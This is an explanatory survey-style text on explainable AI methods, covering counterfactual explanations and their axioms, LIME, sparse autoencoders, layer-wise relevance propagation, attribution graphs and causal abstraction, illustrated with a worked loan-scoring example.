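- *Novelty*: an explanation lists only values that the case lacks.
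- *Strong Validity*: every possible case with the listed values gets a different decision.
- *Weak Validity*: putting the listed values into the case at hand changes its decision.

Let κ be the classifier, and let x↓E be the case x changed to take the values in the explanation E. Weak Validity requires that κ(x↓E) ≠ κ(x). Strong Validity requires that κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for every case y that contains E.

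Their running example is a classifier that predicts where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that the axioms in each of seven sets are incompatible. One set is Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness. This conflict arises in the two cases that lead to the mountain, mild with climbing and freezing with skiing, which have no value in common. Coreness therefore permits only an empty explanation, which Non-Triviality excludes.

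Success is also incompatible with the combination of Feasibility and Sceptical Validity. For example, suppose a classifier predicts the cinema when the day is freezing and a friend likes reading. It still predicts the cinema if the day is mild instead, if the friend likes climbing instead, or if the day is mild and the friend likes skiing. Changing the temperature, the activity or both therefore does not guarantee a different decision.

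A third clash involves Success, Novelty and Strong Validity. For example, a lender might approve only people with a high income and no debt, and an applicant might have a low income and no debt. Only a high income and no debt together guarantee approval, but Novelty rules out that combination because she already has no debt.

All seven sets include Success. A method that never returned anything would satisfy the other eight axioms. In practice, choosing a method therefore means deciding which guarantees are worth leaving some people without an explanation.

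The axioms distinguish five types of counterfactual. A *necessary* reason lists values whose absence would change the decision, and a *sufficient* reason lists values whose presence would change it.

| Type | What it lists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values that every case with this decision has | For the beach: hot |
| Sceptical necessary | Values of this case that cannot change without changing its decision | For mild and climbing: mild |
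| Global sufficient | Values that exclude this decision in every case | For freezing and reading: freezing and skiing |
| Sceptical sufficient | Values that do the same, all of them new to the case | For freezing and reading: hot |
| Credulous sufficient | New values that change the decision in this case, though perhaps not in others | For freezing and reading: skiing |

The skiing example shows why the last type is the weakest. A friend who preferred skiing to reading would go to the mountain on a freezing day, but would still go to the cinema on a mild day.

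Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce this weakest type, including every method that searches for the nearest input that gets a different decision. These methods differ only in how they rank the candidates. An income of 50 is a reason of this type, since it would have been enough for the applicant, but a person with an income of 50, a debt of 25 and a late mark scores only 12.5.

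Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons suit people better where they exist, because "if it had not been hot" covers mild and freezing days at once. They base this on earlier cognitive research, not a new experiment. But numerical features will often have no necessary reasons. The applicant has none, because the lender would still refuse her if her income were 29 and her debt 21, with or without the late mark. Credulous reasons always exist, and one run of the model is enough to check one, whereas checking a guarantee can mean ruling out exceptions across all possible cases.

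The axioms also leave out the foil, since they require only that the decision change. On the freezing day, a friend who had hoped for the beach needs to hear about the temperature, while one who had hoped for the mountain needs to hear about skiing.

### Models that do not classify

Edges can also be computed for a model that predicts a number, even though it has no decision boundary, because the formula of Wachter and colleagues needs only a target value. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, on a scale where 0 is average. They then asked what would have given each student a predicted grade of 0. For one student with a prediction of 0.17, the answer was an exam score of 34 instead of 39.

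This works, but the boundary now comes from the question rather than the model, so different targets give different explanations. If the loan applicant asked what would have given her a score of 10, clearing the late mark would be a complete answer. In 2020, Freiesleben found few uses of counterfactuals outside classification and tables of data. Counterfactuals are harder to apply to a program that writes text, because someone first has to decide which differences between two texts count as a different outcome.

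### Changes that nobody could make

The law school example also produced people who could not exist. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 when it used an unscaled squared distance. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. This made the race values valid, but one student's earlier grade average came out as −1.6. Scaling the distance removed such grades.

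A counterfactual that is possible in general can still be useless to the person who gets it. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues distinguish two requirements in *Counterfactual Training* (2026). A *plausible* counterfactual resembles real cases with the desired decision, such as those of people who have repaid their loans. An *actionable* one involves only changes that the person can make, so it cannot require a young applicant to be older.

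A developer can restrict the search to features that people can change, but Amgoud and Cooper point out that Success may then fail. If the applicant could change neither her income nor her debt, there would be no counterfactual to give her, because clearing the late mark would leave her at 10.

Altmeyer and colleagues change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly generate counterfactuals for a sample of cases and penalise the model when these look unlike real members of the target class. They also protect features that people cannot change. In their experiments, the implausibility of counterfactuals fell by up to 90%, and when some features were protected, the changes needed to reach the desired decision were 19% smaller on average. This helps a lender that is about to build a model, but it does not explain a decision that an older model has already made, because the new training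 moves the decision boundary.

The best defence of impossible counterfactuals is that they have uses besides advice. When Wachter and colleagues restricted race to the values 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for black students always included being white. No student could act on that, but it was evidence that the predictions depended on race, which could give a student grounds for a complaint. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Counterfactuals can also prompt people to check their data. For example, an applicant who learns that a record of late payment counted against her may know that she has never paid late.

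### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Searching for one is almost the same as searching for a counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues describe one form of adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for finding the two are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their solutions can be. This is a problem for the principle of computing edges, because the nearest picture with a different label explains nothing to a person if it is the same picture with invisible noise.

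*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) argues that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in what their features mean. People can make sense of a change in income, for example, but usually not of a change in thousands of pixel values.

Freiesleben replies that the two differ by definition, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified and a counterfactual does not. He imagines a perfect classifier of handwritten digits. For an image of a 3, there is still a closest image that the classifier labels 9, but that image really is a 9, so it is a counterfactual and not an adversarial example. In lending, an applicant who gets a loan by reporting two more pets than she owns has exploited an error, whereas one who gets it by earning more has not.

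The distinction is sound, but real classifiers make mistakes, and a search program needs the true label to check whether it has found one. Freiesleben also explains why the problem is worst for images. Possible images vastly outnumber realistic ones, and training images from different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs.

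One remedy is to accept only realistic images as counterfactuals. Another is to use models that resist adversarial changes. Such models give more meaningful counterfactuals, but they are often much less accurate, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026). Altmeyer and colleagues' training method also made their models more resistant, partly because it uses unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples.

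Filtering for realism can hide a model's weaknesses. Altmeyer and colleagues note that a method can find plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. The user then sees a sensible reason and never learns that invisible noise would also have changed the decision. A developer looking for faults would want to see the noise, because it shows where the model's decision boundary lies.

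### After the model is retrained

A nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so even a small change can invalidate it when a lender updates its model. If the lender raised its threshold from 20 to 22, the applicant who had increased her income to 50 would be refused again, though an income of 55 would still be enough.

Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often this happens. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals with eight methods, and tested them on 200 changed versions of each network. There were eight kinds of change, including small shifts in the network's parameters, new training data and a different architecture. On a breast cancer dataset, 96% of the counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues survived small parameter shifts, but only 50% survived retraining on the same data from a different random starting point.

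Six of the eight methods were designed to withstand changes to the model, but some withstood only the kind they were designed for. One, APΔS, scored 94% on the breast cancer data under small shifts and 11% after a new random start. Another, RobX, never fell below 99.4% on any dataset or kind of change, but its stricter version required the largest changes from people. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the same trade-off: the more models have to agree on the new decision, the further the counterfactual moves from the boundary. However, distance alone does not ensure robustness. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, a simple nearest-neighbour method moved people as far as the robust methods did, yet was 12 to 18 percentage points less robust on three of the four datasets.

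The original explanation remains true after retraining. The old model would have approved the applicant at an income of 50, and she can still use that fact to contest the refusal. But the explanation no longer works as advice, so a lender that offers counterfactuals as advice has reason to recommend more than the minimum. The result for new random starts is more troubling because neither the data nor the applicants had changed. Half of those counterfactuals depended on an accident of training, so they poorly explain what in an applicant's own case led to the decision.

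## Reducing an explanation to few enough parts to follow

A counterfactual explanation is usually short. An applicant who learns that an income of 50 would have got her the loan learns nothing about how the lender treats debt or scores other people. Ronge and colleagues therefore also place counterfactuals under their principle of dimensionality reduction, or simplification, which takes three forms:

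- *Scope*: the explanation covers one decision or the whole model, but not both.
- *Model*: a simpler model stands in for the original. An extracted decision tree, for example, reaches its answer in fewer steps than a neural network.
- *Input*: the explanation mentions only the features that matter most.

Each form has a drawback. A stand-in for the whole model may approximate it poorly, a stand-in for one decision holds only for similar cases, and a list of the most important features leaves out the others. Many methods combine the forms. The counterfactual about income, for example, covers one decision, leaves out everything about the model except its decision boundary, and mentions one feature.

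In statistics, dimensionality reduction has a narrower meaning. Principal component analysis, the best-known technique, replaces the variables in a dataset with fewer new ones, each a weighted sum of the old ones, chosen to preserve as much of the variation in the data as possible. If the lender's customers with high incomes also tended to have high debts, the technique might merge income and debt into one variable. The merged variable would describe the customers rather than the lender's decisions, and few applicants would know what to do about a mixture of income and debt.

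### How LIME weighs simplicity against faithfulness

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME with a formula that contains both goals. For an input x and a model f, the explanation is the simple model g that solves

min over g in G: L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

G is a family of simple models, such as linear models or decision trees. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues use

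L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered version of the input, and z′ is the same version in terms that a person can understand. D is the distance from the original, so πₓ gives less weight to distant versions. σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. The complexity Ω could be the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. In practice, Ω is zero for up to K features and infinite for more, which limits the explanation to K features.

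The procedure has six steps:

1. Describe the input in understandable parts. For a text, these are the words it contains. For an image, they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Remove a random selection of the parts, and repeat this many times.
3. Run the model on each altered input and record its output.
4. Weight each result by its closeness to the original input.
5. Pick K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful features to zero.
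6. Fit the weights of those K parts by least squares.

One of their examples is a classifier that sorts messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the test messages, but LIME's short list of words for one message revealed a fault that this figure did not show. The list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

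Either the description or the family of simple models can prevent a good explanation. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the colour is everywhere in the image. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered inputs and showing the result to the user.

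### A linear stand-in for the lender's formula

For the loan applicant, a linear model fitted to a very narrow neighbourhood would be

stand-in score = income − 1.5 × debt − 10 × late mark + 10

Each weight is the effect on her score of changing one input from its current value. A unit of income raises her score by 1. A unit of debt lowers it by 1.5, because she has a late mark. The late mark itself lowers it by 10, half her debt of 20. The constant makes the total equal her true score of 0.

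The stand-in is also exact for everyone else with a late mark. For people without one, it is off by 10 − ½ × debt, because a linear model cannot represent how a late mark increases the effect of debt. It gives the reference input 45 instead of 40. A wider neighbourhood would not fix this. If people with and without a late mark counted equally, the weight of debt would be −1.25, which is wrong for both groups.

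Suppose the user now allows only two features. One candidate is income − 1.5 × debt, which still gives the right score to everyone with a late mark.

| | True score | Three features | Two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her colleague: income 30, debt 10, no late mark | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Reference input | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| Income 50, debt 30, no late mark | 20 | 15 | 5 |

With the threshold at 20, the three-feature version gets the last person's decision wrong. The two-feature version gets the colleague's wrong as well, and it leaves out the late mark. This omission doesn't affect an applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off, but it removes the fact that a regulator needs when investigating how the lender treats late payers.

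### Ways of measuring size

The simplest way to measure an explanation's size is to count its parts, but the result depends on which parts one counts. A decision tree with at most ten yes-or-no questions on each path can have 1,024 end points, so it can be short for someone following one case but long for someone reading the whole tree. For a set of rules, one can count the rules or the conditions in each. For weights, the usual measure is *sparsity*, which means how few of them are nonzero.

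*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) applies sparsity to counterfactuals by requiring that only a few features change. For images, it counts changes to interpretable variables in an internal description of the image, rather than changes to pixels. It also calls for several different counterfactuals per image, because a single one may miss other flaws in the model. The two requirements conflict, since each added counterfactual makes the explanation longer.

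*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write an explanation in an agreed code. It makes explanations of different forms comparable and accounts for the size of their vocabulary. Naming one of 8 features takes 3 bits, while naming one of 65,536 takes 16. Adding the bits needed to correct the explanation's errors gives a single total, so an extra term is worthwhile only if it shortens the corrections by more bits than the term itself takes to write. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula for hard-to-vary explanations has the same structure.

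By this measure, the linear stand-in for the loan is no simpler than the lender's own formula, since it has four terms and the formula has three. It is simpler only for someone who finds interactions between features harder to understand than extra terms. Whether people do is a question for experiments.

### Do smaller explanations help people?

People prefer shorter explanations. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) describes a study of software that schedules meetings for several parties. Participants compared two explanations of the same decision, one citing two parties' preferences and the other citing three or four. They found the shorter explanation easier to understand. The effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 when the longer explanation cited three preferences and 0.62 when it cited four. But people can find an explanation easier to understand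 without understanding the decision better.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models made the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

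People who saw a two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. They followed those predictions no more closely than people with a hidden eight-feature model, although following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate. The model valued a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too highly because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. When a note pointed out the unusual layout, the difference almost disappeared, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. That supports showing fewer weights, but even seeing only two did not help people catch the mistake.

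*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared different kinds of complexity. Of the 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis. Participants used sets of rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Lengthening the rule set added about 10 seconds to an answer. Adding new concepts, which were combinations of conditions used repeatedly in the rules, added about 20 seconds. On average, each new concept took as much time as five or six extra lines. Repeating a condition in several rules added a few seconds at most.

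Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rule set defined each concept under its own name than when it wrote the conditions out in full. The researchers had expected named concepts to save time, since a name can replace a long condition. None of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants knew that accuracy came before speed. Lage and colleagues also cite evidence for longer explanations from an earlier study of a recommendation system by Kulesza and colleagues, in which completeness was important for users to form an accurate picture of how the system worked.

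A newer experiment separates two ways of shortening an explanation. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, first define when a detail is safe to drop. Let P be a set of rules, F the facts of a case, and AS(P ∪ F) the conclusions that follow from them. A simplification m is safe for a given set of cases if, for every F in the set,

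m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

Simplifying the rules and facts before reasoning gives the same result as reasoning first and simplifying afterwards. Suppose a flower has a scent if it is spiky, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. Suppose also that flowers in water or mud need water. If every flower in the set is spiky, *removal* can delete the spikiness condition. *Clustering* can merge the two habitats into a single one, "water or mud".

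They then asked participants to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti after seeing two explained examples of each. People who saw clustered explanations classified new cases more accurately than people who saw the full ones. Removal alone did not improve accuracy significantly. People who saw explanations with both changes answered faster than people who saw full or only clustered explanations, which suggests that removal caused the gain in speed. The overall effect on accuracy only just reached statistical significance, and the groups were small, with between 15 and 44 people each. They report 99 participants, but the group sizes add up to 97. The clusters were plain lists such as "water or mud", with no new names, which fits Lage and colleagues' finding that named concepts slow people down.

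Whether brevity helps also depends on the task. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) generated feature attributions that were as faithful as possible, with or without an added requirement of sparsity. Among the 156 participants, those who had to predict a model's decision under time pressure did best with sparse attributions. Without time pressure, sparsity made no clear difference. Participants who had to detect whether the model had used a forbidden feature did best with the most faithful attributions. That feature's influence was often small, so a sparse explanation could omit it. The study had a median of only ten people per condition, so its estimates are imprecise, but the pattern is plausible. It matches the loan example, in which the regulator needs to see the late mark even though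 the applicant can do without it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Some explanation methods seem to do the opposite of reducing. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one in terms of many more features than the state has numbers. At each layer, for example, the language model Gemma-2-2B represents its current position in a text as 2,304 numbers. A single one of these numbers often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because the model stores more features than it has numbers, each as a direction in the space that the numbers span. The autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It turns the state x into a list of feature strengths z, rebuilds an approximation x̂ from them, and learns by minimising the average of

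‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Other versions replace the second term with a fixed limit on how many features can be active.

A sparse autoencoder reduces the explanation of a single input but expands the explanation of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. Describing one state with 160 active features takes far fewer parts than the layer's original 2,304 numbers, but describing everything the layer can represent takes all 73,728 features, which is 32 times as many. The larger set also adds to the description length, since naming a feature takes about 16 bits, compared with 11 for one of the original numbers.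 The psychologist George Miller put the number of items people can keep in mind at about seven, so even with only 160 active features, someone still has to select the ones that matter.

The reduction is also useless if the features mean nothing. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data for which they had chosen the 3,200 true features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost only the most common features.

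Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed part of the network at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how easily another model could describe their features, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the language model's behaviour. The partly random versions still learned something, since the rest of the network could adapt. But because they scored nearly as well, a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

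The tests may be partly at fault. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from the standard test suite. At some settings, two of them gave autoencoders lower scores the longer the autoencoders were trained. Of 34 scores, covering all the settings and some basic measures of reconstruction, only seven could reliably tell four similar autoencoders apart. Poor measures weaken the case against autoencoders as well as the case for them, because a real improvement could go unnoticed.

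Making autoencoders larger does not reliably help. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of autoencoders for image models with concepts that people had labelled, and found that adding features could weaken the match. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that larger autoencoders rebuild the internal state more accurately but often perform no better, or worse, on practical tasks.

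Sparse autoencoders have disappointed most clearly on practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal state. The team then made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly reports that adding autoencoders to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement across many datasets. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 the DeepMind team had given up the aim of understanding models completely in favour of work that it could test on concrete tasks.

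These comparisons favour probes because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. A probe cannot find a concept that nobody has thought of. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* therefore sees discovering features without labels as the clearest advantage of autoencoders. Researchers also build attribution graphs from similar features to map how a model's features influence one another. A list of 73,728 candidate features can be useful for discovery even if most are unreliable, provided someone checks the interesting ones by other means.

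### What a simplification leaves out

The main objection to dimensionality reduction is that every simplification omits something true of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. Rudin and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions should be made with simple models rather than with simplified explanations of complex ones. When nobody knows how to replace a large model with a simple one, the question is whether an incomplete explanation can still be good.

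Philosophy of science offers a reply, because scientific explanations simplify too. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, yet the law explains why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods *idealisations*, and many regard them as a normal part of good explanations. Rosenblatt's perceptron was likewise an idealised model of the brain.

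The comparison supports only some simplifications. The gas law works at ordinary pressures because the size and attraction of molecules make little difference there. Physicists know that it fails at high pressures and have corrections for them. A simplified explanation of an AI model is acceptable on the same grounds if its omissions make little difference to the question at hand and the user knows where it stops working. The formula income − 1.5 × debt meets both conditions when the lender presents it as a rule for people with a late mark. In the terms of Saribatur and colleagues, the late mark is safe to remove for that set of cases. The lender misleads the applicant's colleague and the regulator if it presents the formula as its rule for everyone.

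Leaving things out can also make a correct explanation too coarse to give any insight, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out. For example, "Your score was below 20" is true of every refused applicant but doesn't help any of them understand why they were refused.

Explanations of AI models are often less thoroughly tested than the gas law. Physicists tested the law for centuries in many different conditions, whereas LIME produces a new stand-in for each decision, and a user may see it only once. But AI models are much easier to experiment on than gases. A lender can easily run its model on thousands of invented applicants, find those for whom the stand-in gives the wrong decision, and state next to the explanation which people it does not cover.

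## Tracing an output through the model's internal steps

A stand-in formula such as income − 1.5 × debt can give the right score for every applicant with a late mark without showing how the lender's program calculates it. Ronge and colleagues define traceability as the principle that an explanation should show the model's own steps, whereas blaming deals only with the input features. For the refused applicant, blaming assigns a number to her late mark. A trace shows that the program subtracted her debt of 20 from her income of 30, calculated an extra penalty of 10 because of the late mark, and subtracted that too, which left 0.

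Regulators also use the word "trace" for record-keeping. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically so that others can trace how they operated. The lender's log might contain the version of the formula, the input data and the date of the decision. An auditor could use it to find that someone had typed in the wrong debt, which a trace of the arithmetic would not reveal. But the log would contain the score of 0 without the steps that led to it.

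### Why a complete trace explains so little

The owner of a neural network can record and change any number it computes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares this with the situation of brain scientists, who have far less access to what they study. It also cites many philosophers and psychologists who argue that even perfect access to the brain would leave us far from understanding thought.

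A physician could follow MYCIN's chain of rules because each rule was about something familiar, such as an infection or a test result. A single number inside a neural network usually has no such meaning, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes. Ronge and colleagues conclude that tracing one path through a very large model would be meaningless. Explanation methods therefore examine the model only at critical points, for instance by visualising what one layer of an image classifier responds to.

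Other methods compress the trace. Layer-wise relevance propagation carries a single quantity back through the network. Attribution graphs replace some of the network's parts with more readable ones. Causal abstraction tests whether a short algorithm matches the network's internal computation.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It starts from the output score, which it calls *relevance*, and passes it back from each neuron to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, then a neuron i in the layer before it receives

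Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the output of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to j. The fractions for each neuron j add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = f(x)

This is the *conservation rule*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists choosing such a rule as one of the five mathematical choices that determine what an attribution means.

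A tiny network with two hidden neurons can reproduce the lender's formula:

h₁ = max(0, income − debt)

h₂ = max(0, ½ × debt + 50 × late mark − 50)

score = h₁ − h₂

The neuron h₂ computes the extra penalty. For someone with a late mark, the two 50s cancel and leave half the debt. For anyone else the sum is negative, so h₂ is 0. The network's output matches the formula for everyone whose debt is at most 100 and no larger than their income.

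The applicant's own score of 0 would make the rule divide by zero, so take a customer with an income of 60, a debt of 20 and a late mark. For this customer h₁ is 40, h₂ is 10 and the score is 30. Relevance then flows back in two stages:

1. *From the output to the hidden neurons.* The contributions are 40 and −10, so h₁ receives 40 and h₂ receives −10.
2. *From the hidden neurons to the inputs.* The 40 in h₁ came from 60 of income and −20 of debt, and they receive those amounts. The 10 in h₂ came from 10 of debt, 50 of late mark and a constant of −50. Since h₂ has a relevance of −10, these receive −10, −50 and +50.

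| | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Debt | −20 | −10 | −30 |
| Late mark | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Constant | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Sum | 40 | −10 | 30 |

Conservation ensures that the shares add up to the output at every stage, but it doesn't make any single share meaningful. The late mark receives −50, although clearing it would raise the score by only 10. The −50 comes from the 50 that switches the penalty on and off. Replacing that 50 with 100 would leave every applicant's score unchanged, but the late mark would receive −100. Practical versions of LRP treat constants differently and add small terms to avoid dividing by numbers near zero.

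Ronge and colleagues describe LRP as a bridge between traceability and blaming, because it follows paths through the network but displays only a heatmap of the input. The table's two middle columns separate the basic charge for debt from the extra penalty, but a user who sees only the totals cannot tell the two apart. Tracing layer by layer may not affect the heatmap at all. Sarpong and Commey note that in networks of this type without constants, a common version of LRP reduces to multiplying each input by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. Anyone can compute that product without tracing relevance from layer to layer.

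### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, keep the intermediate steps in the explanation. They work at Anthropic, and their method is for language models, which combine two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. The method replaces the MLPs and proceeds as follows:

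1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that imitates the outputs of the MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a very large number of features, few of them active at once, so that people can label them. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones.
2. Choose a prompt and put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Hold the attention patterns fixed, and add error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
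3. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words), the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The link from feature s to feature t has the strength aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is the weight between them. The strengths of all the links into a feature add up to its input.
4. Remove the nodes and links that have little influence on the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links.
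5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. Suppress or amplify a group in the original model, and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

One of their graphs explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. Some paths estimate the size of the sum, while another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98. It still seemed to work out the last digit separately from the size, but by adding the 9 to itself, which gives a last digit of 8. By that logic, suppressing the 9 should have made the model add the 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. The experiment supports the separation into size and last digit more strongly than the exact account of how the digits combine.

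How much of a model the graphs cover depends on the measure:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which the model predicts the same next token after full replacement, without error terms | 50% |
| Inputs to the important nodes that do not come from error terms, in one example graph | 80% |
| Influence on the output that goes back to the prompt and not to error terms, in the same graph | 61% |
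| Rank correlation between a feature's predicted influence on another feature and the effect of removing it | 0.72 |

The 50% is for the largest transcoder on a small 18-layer model, tested on prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The next two figures describe a single pruned graph and are not averages. Pruning reduces coverage somewhat. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on the measure in the second row, and the default pruning setting reduced it to 55 nodes and its score to 0.70.

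On the prompt under study, the graph always reproduces the model's output because the error terms make up any difference, so the match is not evidence that the steps are right. That evidence has to come from the interventions. One layer after an intervention, the replacement model and the original model changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

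Some graphs leave out the key step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option as correct, because this happened in the attention layers. In the graph for a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, and nobody could trace the refusal to its source. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a public version of the method that May, says the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps. In July, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

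Making a graph easier to read can also make it less accurate. For a prompt asking for the country that matches Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of seven features, all about Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into features of the first layer, which spares the reader the repetition. But if the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works. Simplification and traceability conflict here, and the choice depends on whether the reader needs the main idea or the actual sequence.

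### Testing a whole algorithm against a network

*Causal abstraction* is a formal standard for when a short algorithm matches a network's internal steps. It requires the two to react in the same way when someone changes an intermediate value. The usual test needs two inputs, a *base* b and a *source* s. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base, but replaces one intermediate value with the value it would have had on the source. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network. The algorithm passes if

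y_N(s→b) = y_A(s→b) for every pair of inputs

where y_N and y_A are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap. The share of pairs on which they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The loan formula shows why ordinary outputs are not enough. The lender could compute the total deduction for debt in two ways:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step | extra = ½ × debt × late mark | multiplier = 1 + ½ × late mark |
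| Deduction | debt + extra | debt × multiplier |
| For the applicant | 20 + 10 = 30 | 20 × 1.5 = 30 |
| After the swap | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 × 1.5 = 30 |

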